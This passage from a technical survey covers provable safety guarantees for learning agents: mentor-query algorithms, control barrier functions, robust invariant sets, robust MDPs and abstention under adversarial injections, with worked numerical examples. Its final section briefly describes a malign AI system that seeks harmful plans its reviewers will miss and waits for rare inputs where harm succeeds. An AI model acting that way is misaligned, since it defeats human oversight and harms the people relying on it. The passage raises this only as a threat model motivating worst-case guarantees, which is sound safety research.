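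This calculation adds κ to the other terms instead of multiplying by it. The bound in the 2025 paper has the same form, LT^(−1/(2n+2))(d log T + κ) up to a constant. It falls slightly more slowly with T but is much better for large κ. (That paper defines regret through logarithms of payoffs, so its bound for products also requires every payoff to stay above some positive minimum. Its bound for sums doesn't.)

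Computation is another obstacle, because the agent has to keep a weight for every policy on the list. For n = 1 and a million rounds, the list has up to 410,000 policies when d = 1 but about 10⁵⁶ when d = 10. The 2025 paper says its version of the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### What a gradual payoff can't prevent

Local generalization doesn't help if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the line into many equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right. The right action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The wrong action has the same payoff at both ends, but its payoff falls with slope L to a minimum at the centre. Since both actions are equally safe where two sections meet, the right action can switch there without violating local generalization.

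Suppose the agent receives a million uniform inputs spread over 1,000 sections and can ask 100 questions, with L = 1. The wrong action's risk is 1 in 2,000 at the centre of a section and 1 in 4,000 on average. The agent can ask in at most 100 sections, and answers in one section don't help in another, so it can only guess in the other 900. It receives about 900,000 inputs there and is wrong on about half of them, so the risks add up to about 112. The agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, although the mentor never causes one.

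The adversary can't strengthen this construction just by adding sections, because narrower sections make each mistake milder. With a million sections, an agent that was wrong in every round would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. The agent fails even if it knows L and all the inputs in advance.

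The number of coin tosses is also the VC dimension of this class of policies, so the dimension grows without limit as T grows. The positive results avoid this problem by holding the dimension d fixed.

### What happens when the payoff is yes or no

Without local generalization, a fixed d is not enough. In the earlier theorem about a single hidden interval, one mistake is fatal and the agent almost certainly makes one, even though the class has VC dimension 2 and the inputs are uniform, which is about as easy as ordinary learning gets.

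The same interval is almost harmless when the payoff changes gradually. Its width in the earlier example was 1 in 10,000. With L = 1, the wrong action inside it therefore has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that never discovers the interval makes about a hundred mistakes there in a million rounds, for a total risk of about 0.25%. The two cases differ only in how sharply the payoff falls at the interval's edges.

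An agent can still learn some tasks with yes-or-no payoffs. The theorem concerns intervals, which can lie undetected between two identical answers, but a single threshold is enclosed by the known answers on either side of it. An agent that asks whenever an input falls between the nearest of these answers never makes a mistake. It asks only when an input is closer to the threshold than every earlier input on the same side, which happens at most about 27 times on average in a million rounds with uniform inputs.

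This agent also copes with an adversary limited to density ratio κ. If the next input falls in the gap with probability q, the density limit means the gap narrows by at least q²/(4κ) on average. The gap can't narrow by more than 1 in total, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the agent asks at most 2√(κT) questions on average over T rounds. For κ = 100 and a million rounds, that is 20,000 questions, or 2% of rounds.

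If an adversary can choose any input, an agent cannot stay safe even in the single-threshold problem unless it keeps asking the mentor. Suppose the threshold is uniformly random, and the adversary, who knows where it is, always shows the midpoint of the interval that still contains it. Each of the two actions is then equally likely to be right in every round, so an agent that goes ten rounds without asking has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them.

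When the payoff is gradual, bisection is no longer an effective attack, because it leads the adversary to inputs where both actions are almost equally safe. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for this case, in which the agent divides the line into small buckets. The agent asks the mentor the first time an input lands in a bucket and reuses the answer for later inputs there. After a bucket has received a certain number of inputs, the agent splits it in half and asks again in each half.

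For a million rounds on a line of length 1, the agent might use buckets of width 1/20,000 and split each after 50 inputs. It then asks at most 100,000 questions. It makes mistakes only in the bucket that contains the edge, at most 50 before each split, and every split halves the cost of a mistake. The added risk is therefore at most

50 × (L/20,000) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.005L.

For L = 1 this is 0.5%, far below the 26% that the general algorithm guarantees with a similar number of questions, and it doesn't depend on κ. The same method works for any mentor whose action switches a limited number of times along a line.

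The table summarizes these results. "Possible" means that an agent can make both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks a question go to 0.

| | Random inputs, or an adversary with finite κ | An adversary that chooses inputs freely |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual payoff (local generalization) | Possible for mentor classes with finite VC dimension | Possible for finite Littlestone dimension, and on a line if the mentor switches a limited number of times; unresolved for finite VC dimension in general |
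| Yes-or-no payoff | Impossible for intervals, even with uniform inputs; possible for a single threshold | Impossible even for a single threshold |

Thresholds show that infinite Littlestone dimension isn't always an obstacle when payoffs are gradual. The 2024 paper leaves open what happens for other classes or for inputs with many coordinates, and that question is still unresolved.

### When actions change what comes next

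So far the comparison has used the same inputs for the agent and the mentor. But a robot's actions determine where it goes, so one that takes a wrong turn may never see the places its mentor would have reached. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues models this case as a Markov decision process, in which each new state is drawn from a distribution that depends on the present state and action. Some moves are irreversible, nobody resets the agent, and the number of states may be infinite.

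Regret here is the total reward the mentor would collect from the same starting point, minus what the agent collects. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1. If the mentor goes to "Heaven" on the first step and the agent goes to "Hell", regret grows by nearly 1 on every later step.

The main assumption is again local generalization, now applied to where actions lead. Copying the action the mentor took in a nearby state changes the probability of any set of next states by at most L times the distance between the two states. Each copied action then has a small chance of sending the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. If these chances add up to at most R over the run, the agent loses at most RT in reward from reaching worse states. When the reward also satisfies local generalization, the agent loses at most another R from taking worse actions in the states it does reach.

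An agent whose total regret in the catastrophe model is at most R therefore has reward regret of at most (T + 1)R. If R goes to 0 as T grows, so does the average loss per step. The same algorithm works unchanged, which explains why the paper requires a limit on the total risk rather than the average.

In this setting κ is a property of the environment, which must ensure that whatever the agent does, the distribution of its next state has density ratio at most κ relative to one fixed base distribution. Random wheel slip might spread the next state enough to meet this condition. A deterministic system, in which each action leads to one exact next state, doesn't meet it unless there are only finitely many such states or the base distribution puts enough probability on them. For a deterministic system that fails the condition, the guarantee needs a mentor class with finite Littlestone dimension.

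The agent also aims only to do as well as its mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) shows that an agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment.

### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to consult. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing has Lipschitz constant L and is positive at the origin, which represents a fully familiar input. Unlike the agent with a mentor, this agent observes a noisy version of the reward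 whenever it commits.

Two impossibility results show why an agent has to be cautious and where caution stops helping. Suppose committing at distance r from the origin earns 1 − Lr, and inputs come from a distribution whose average distance from the origin is infinite. Then an agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard algorithms do to try every option, has infinite expected regret.

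Suppose that every input lies at distance T. Committing might earn 1 everywhere, or it might earn 1 − LT at these inputs, and the agent can't tell which without trying. The agent may lose LT − 1 if it commits once and may give up a reward of T if it never commits, so its regret is proportional to T in at least one of the two cases.

The paper's algorithm abstains beyond a distance of log T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds, and divides the region inside into small cubes. It commits in each cube until the rewards show, with high confidence, that committing there is harmful. For a million rounds and one coordinate, this region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,800 cubes with sides of 0.01.

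For random inputs from any fixed distribution, the average regret goes to 0, but the bound is again weak at practical sizes. Its main term for one coordinate is T^(2/3)(log T)², multiplied by a constant that depends on L and the noise. For a million rounds, the term is about 1.9 million before the constant, which is more than the agent would lose by always abstaining.

This agent learns by making mistakes whose loss is at most about L log T, which Liaw and Plaut treat as bad but not catastrophic. A yes-or-no catastrophe inside the trusted region would break the Lipschitz assumption, and the agent might trigger it the first time it committed in the wrong cube. They also note that a long enough run eventually makes up for any single loss in their model. They leave worst-case sequences of inputs to future work.

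## Guarantees that hold for every state in a set

Averaging is one way to replace the jump in risk at the edge of the catastrophe set with a slope. Another is to measure how far away the set is. Write D(x) for the distance from x to the nearest point of C. One route from x to C goes to x′ first and then on to the point of C nearest to x′, so

D(x) ≤ distance(x, x′) + D(x′).

The same is true with x and x′ swapped, so moving a given distance changes D by at most that distance, however jagged C is. If D(x) is more than r, no displacement of length r or less can move x into C, regardless of who picks the displacement or what they know.

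### Margins compared with risk limits

A robot held to a smoothed-risk limit of 0.001 can move closer to the edge when its wheels improve, and so lose its protection against map errors. A fixed margin, such as 31 centimetres, keeps the robot at the same distance from the edge.

A risk limit can also fail to protect against a small catastrophe set. Suppose a strip 0.2 millimetres wide sets off an explosion if the robot comes to rest on it. With a noise width of 10 centimetres, a robot that aims at the strip hits it 0.08% of the time, which is within the limit, but a selector that can cancel the slip hits it every time. A margin rules out the whole neighbourhood of the strip.

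Margins have two drawbacks. First, the worst cases must be added in full, because a selector may make them coincide. If a map error, a push and a slip can each reach 10 centimetres, the robot needs a margin of more than 30 centimetres, whereas three independent normal errors with standard deviations of 10 centimetres have a combined standard deviation of only about 17 centimetres. Second, a margin gives certainty only against displacements that have a maximum size, and normally distributed slips have no maximum.

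In high dimensions, there may be hardly any margin. Gradient search finds errors very close to most images, so a rule requiring a wide margin would reject nearly every image.

### Staying inside a set under every disturbance

A margin protects against a single displacement. If an adversary pushes the robot 10 centimetres at every step, a 31-centimetre margin lasts for three steps unless the robot can move back in between. Control engineers therefore look for a robust invariant set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines this as a set in which every state has some action that keeps the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance. If the set contains no point of C, an agent that starts inside and always takes such an action stays safe forever.

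The agent has to commit to its action before it learns the disturbance. This order of moves favours the adversary, so the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

We can find the largest such set by working backwards. We start with every state outside C, remove each state from which no action is sure to keep the agent among the states that remain, and repeat until a round removes nothing.

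For example, a robot is in a corridor five cells wide, with a cliff beside cell 1 and a wall beside cell 5. At each step the robot can move one cell sideways, and then the wind can push it one cell either way. Cells 1 and 2 are icy, so the robot can't move under its own power while it is on them.

| Cell | Best move | Worst landing place, wind up to 1 cell | Worst landing place, wind up to 2 cells |
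|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (ice) | over the cliff | over the cliff |
| 2 | none (ice) | cell 1 | over the cliff |
| 3 | to cell 4 | cell 3 | cell 2 |
| 4 | to cell 5 | cell 4 | cell 3 |
| 5 | stay | cell 4 | cell 3 |

With the weaker wind, the first round removes cell 1, because the wind can blow the robot over the cliff from there. The second round removes cell 2, from which the wind can blow the robot into cell 1. The third round removes nothing, so cells 3, 4 and 5 form the robust invariant set. A robot in cell 2 can't fall at the next step, but an adversary controlling the wind can guarantee that it falls at the step after. If the wind were random, with equal chances of blowing towards the cliff, away from it or not at all, the same robot would get back to cell 3 two times in three.

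With a wind of up to two cells, the first round removes cells 1 and 2, the second removes cell 3, and the third removes cells 4 and 5. No cells remain, so an adversary can force a fall within three steps from anywhere in the corridor. Widening the corridor to 100 cells only delays the fall to the 98th step, because at every step the wind can push the robot one cell farther than the robot can move back.

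*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives formulas for how large a disturbance must be before no controller can succeed. In unstable systems, this critical size depends mainly on how fast deviations grow. Suppose the tilt of a balanced pole doubles every second, a motor can correct one degree per second, and a gust hits the pole once a second. A gust of half a degree grows to one degree, which the motor can just cancel before the next gust. If gusts reach 0.6 degrees, the tilt after successive gusts is 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 2.0 and then 3.6 degrees, and the motor can't stop it from growing. Trodden and colleagues apply their conditions to attackers who tamper with control signals. If the tampering exceeds the critical size, the operator can't keep the system safe even after detecting the attack.

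### Barrier functions

An agent with a task to do needs a rule for when to depart from it. A barrier function h is negative throughout C, and the rule requires the agent to choose actions for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

under every allowed disturbance, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts out positive, it can shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, so it never becomes negative. A safety filter checks the action that the task calls for and, if it breaks the rule, substitutes the closest action that doesn't.

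For the robot at the cliff, let h be the distance to the edge, let γ = 0.2, and suppose that pushes move the robot by up to 5 centimetres. At 100 centimetres, at least 80 must remain after the worst push, so the robot may advance 15 centimetres. At 25 centimetres it may not advance at all, and closer than that it must retreat. A berry picker with this filter advances until it is 25 centimetres from the edge and stays about there. It goes as close to the edge as its limit allows, as it did with a limit on smoothed risk, but its safety there does not depend on how many steps it stays.

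Choosing h by hand often gives a set much smaller than necessary. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from a margin function g, such as the distance to C counted as negative inside it, and define

V(x) = min{g(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state)}.

V(x) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from x on, if both sides play as well as possible. In the corridor with the weaker wind, if g is the cell number, except over the cliff, where it is negative, then V is 4 in cells 4 and 5, 3 in cell 3, and negative on the ice. Oh and colleagues prove that V is a valid barrier function and covers the largest possible safe set.

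They trained neural networks to approximate this function for a simulated four-legged robot, alongside an adversary that learned to push it. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with their filter, in 38% with a filter that intervened only at the last moment, and in 16% with no filter. But the theorem applies only to the exact V, not to a network's approximation of it. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6% against this adversary, and a better adversary might cause more failures.

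### Adversaries that choose the odds

In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a stated set and chance then decides each next state, whereas in the corridor the adversary picked the wind directly. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a reward and the other to nothing, and the adversary fixes at the outset which is which. A policy that tosses a coin at every visit is right half the time. A policy that remembers the result of its first try is right every time after that, which raises its guaranteed total from 2.4 to 4.3 if each step's reward counts for 0.9 times the previous one's. But if the wrong action were a catastrophe, remembering the result would not help, because the first try would still be a coin toss.

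Grand-Clément also shows that computing the worst case can be very hard, even for a fixed policy. In his proof, an adversary tries to keep a system away from a rewarded state for as long as possible, and its best strategy is a round trip that visits every other state exactly once. Researchers know of no efficient general method for finding such trips.

The calculation becomes manageable if the adversary can choose separately for every state and action. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) warns that this freedom can make policies overly conservative. For example, on a ridge with a cliff on either side, the adversary can choose a wind that always blows towards the nearer cliff, which is worse than any wind that keeps one direction all day.

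Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, give an efficient procedure for such adversaries, similar to the calculation for the corridor. It starts with a set of bad states and repeatedly adds any state from which, whatever the agent does, the adversary can choose probabilities that give some chance of entering the set. The agent can stay safe with certainty from any state left over. The number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of states. Any positive probability counts, so a transition with a one-in-a-billion chance can rule out a state just as one with a chance of a half can.

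### What has to be known in advance

All of these guarantees assume that somebody can say which states are in C. That assumption is reasonable for a cliff, but for an AI assistant that suggests engineering designs, nobody can write C down or measure the distance to it.

The model of how actions change the state must also be right. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) adds an allowance c to the barrier condition to account for differences between the model and the real system. If the berry-picking robot's model can be wrong by 3 centimetres per step, the robot has to stop at 40 centimetres instead of 25. An estimate of c from ordinary operation may be too small, because an agent that seeks reward may go to states where the model is less accurate.

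The limit on disturbances matters most, since raising it from one cell to two left the corridor with no safe cell. Oh and colleagues describe such a limit, together with the model, as an "operational design domain", and the guarantee doesn't apply outside it. Some disturbances have no limit, and *LEAP-CBF* (2026) includes these in its model.

Designers can still use a worst-case guarantee against normally distributed disturbances if they accept some risk. Suppose a robot has an invariant set for pushes of up to five standard deviations towards the cliff. The robot then stays safe unless a push exceeds that limit, and the probability of this is about 0.03% over 1,000 steps and 25% over a million. This bound holds no matter which states in the set a selector steers the robot to, as long as each push is still random when the selector acts.

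### Abstaining when an adversary injects inputs

When nobody can describe the dangerous inputs beforehand, a system may be able to learn which they are and decline to act when it is unsure. Three papers from 2026 study a learner that receives clean inputs, drawn at random from a base distribution, mixed with any number of inputs injected by an adversary. The learner does not know which are which. A fixed rule from a class of VC dimension d determines the right answer to every input. The learner either answers or abstains, and then sees the right answer. Wrong answers always count against it, but abstentions count only on clean inputs.

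This scoring blocks the adversary's best attack on threshold rules, which is to keep showing inputs from the gap where the threshold might still be. The learner can avoid all mistakes by abstaining on those inputs, just as the agent with a mentor asked about them. Injected inputs only narrow the gap, so they don't increase the small number of clean inputs on which the learner abstains.

Other rules are harder to learn, even with d = 1. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) construct an example from a tree in which the right answer is "yes" along one hidden path and "no" everywhere else. One can think of a million rounds as 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs, with each block showing the branches at one point on the path. Only one branch in a thousand continues the path. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary injects the other 999.

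If a learner always abstains, 1,000 of its abstentions count as errors, all in the clean block. A learner that answers "no" until it has seen the right branch makes about 630 mistakes. Because the learner can't tell which block is clean, the total error of any strategy grows at least in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm for all classes of finite VC dimension when the learner doesn't know the base distribution. The algorithm works against an "oblivious" adversary, which fixes its injections in advance. The paper left a gap between what the algorithm achieved and what it proved impossible, which *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) closes. In the table, α is a parameter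 that designers can set to trade mistakes against abstentions. The entries omit constants and, except in the last row, logarithmic factors.

| Source and setting | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Blanchard, unknown distribution, oblivious adversary | T^(3α) | d² T^(1−α) |
| Blanchard and colleagues, same setting | T^α | d T^(1−α) |
| Edelman and Goel, straight-line boundaries in a plane, unknown distribution | T^(2/3) in total | (included in the total) |
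| Blanchard and colleagues, known distribution, adversary that reacts | d log T | at most 2 |

Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the bound in the second row by more than a constant factor. The general question is still open for unknown distributions and adversaries that react to the learner. They prove nearly matching bounds for some structured classes, but one term in their bound for straight-line boundaries in a plane is about 16 million after a million rounds.

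The algorithm in the last row is simple when d = 1. It tracks the probability ρ that a fresh clean input could still have either answer, and calculates a score of 1 + βρ for some large β. For each new input, it calculates what the score would become under each answer. If both answers would keep the score above three quarters of its current value, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave the higher score. If that answer is wrong, the true answer is the one with the lower score, so the score falls by at least a quarter. The score starts at no more than 1 + β and can't go below 1, so the algorithm makes at most log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes, which is 48 when β is a million.

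This is a strong result for ordinary prediction, but if each mistake had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 48 mistakes would carry a 38% chance of at least one. When the distribution is unknown, the balanced version of the algorithm has an explicit limit of about 6,900 mistakes in a million rounds.

Yu and Blanchard's lower bound shows that learners can't always avoid this by being more cautious. Over a million rounds, some oblivious adversary causes either about one mistake on average or at least 15,800 clean abstentions. A guarantee against catastrophe would also need a limit on the harm from each mistake. Local generalization provides that limit for an agent with a mentor, but none of the three papers assumes one.

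Abstaining must also be safe. Yu and Blanchard suggest that it could trigger a conservative default or human review. A content filter can hold back a post, but a car in fast traffic may have no safe default. And because this model doesn't penalize abstentions on injected inputs, it sets no limit on how many cases an adversary can send to reviewers.

### Whether worst-case standards are too strict

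Omidi and colleagues object that robust control can be too conservative, especially where dangerous events are rare or nobody can specify the worst case precisely. The corridor example supports their objection. If a two-cell gust is possible at all, even once in a million steps, the corridor has no invariant set, so a strict rule would keep the robot out altogether.

Filters can also override an agent unnecessarily. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) studies a filter that tries random sequences of actions and overrides the agent if none of them is safe. If the filter tries 1,582 sequences and then overrides, there is 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the sequences it might have drawn were safe. This limits needless overrides, but the sampling method may still miss safe sequences that it rarely proposes.

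Strictness is needed only for what a selector controls. Suppose an adversary controls the one-cell winds, but two-cell gusts come at random, with a chance of one in a million per step. A robot that starts in cell 5 falls only if there are at least two of these gusts. The first takes it to cell 3, where the adversary can hold it with the one-cell winds, and the second puts it on the ice. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of this is about one in two million, so most people would let the robot use the corridor. If two-cell gusts came 1% of the time, the risk would be 26% over just 100 steps. If the adversary controlled them as well, the robot would fall within three steps, however rare they had been before. *Quantitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) develops algorithms for calculating guaranteed probabilities of this kind.

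Accepting a small risk makes sense here only with a time limit. No cell of the corridor is safe with certainty, so Omidi and colleagues' result implies that the robot must eventually fall. Requiring a 99% chance of safety instead of 100% therefore wouldn't make any cell acceptable for unlimited use.

People also assume the worst for reasons other than facing an adversary, and these reasons don't all call for the same standard. If an AI system is searching for a harmful plan that its reviewers will miss, it isn't reassuring that such plans are a tiny fraction of all plans. But if the worry is that training might happen to produce a dangerous system because many of the possible systems are dangerous, the fraction matters a great deal. If half of them are safe and nothing favours the dangerous ones, the chance of getting a safe one is a half. Cryptographers assume that someone intercepts every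 message, whether or not they believe it, because a method that works under this assumption also works under milder ones.

The kind of failure one is trying to prevent also matters. A failure is benign when a system acts incompetently in an unfamiliar situation, and malign when the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Eliminating every benign failure is probably impossible, and for many of them a limit on the average rate may be enough. A worst-case standard is most valuable against malign failures, because a malign system is itself a selector that can wait for the rare input on which causing harm will succeed. A guarantee that covers only malign failures also requires much less than one that rules out every error.

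The two kinds of failure aren't always easy to separate. A model that predicts people's preferences slightly wrongly fails benignly when people use it to rate ordinary plans. But if an agent searches millions of plans for the highest-rated one, the same errors steer it towards plans that people would hate. An attacker can exploit benign failures in a similar way. So before settling for an average rate, designers need to know what will choose the system's inputs and what will act on its outputs.
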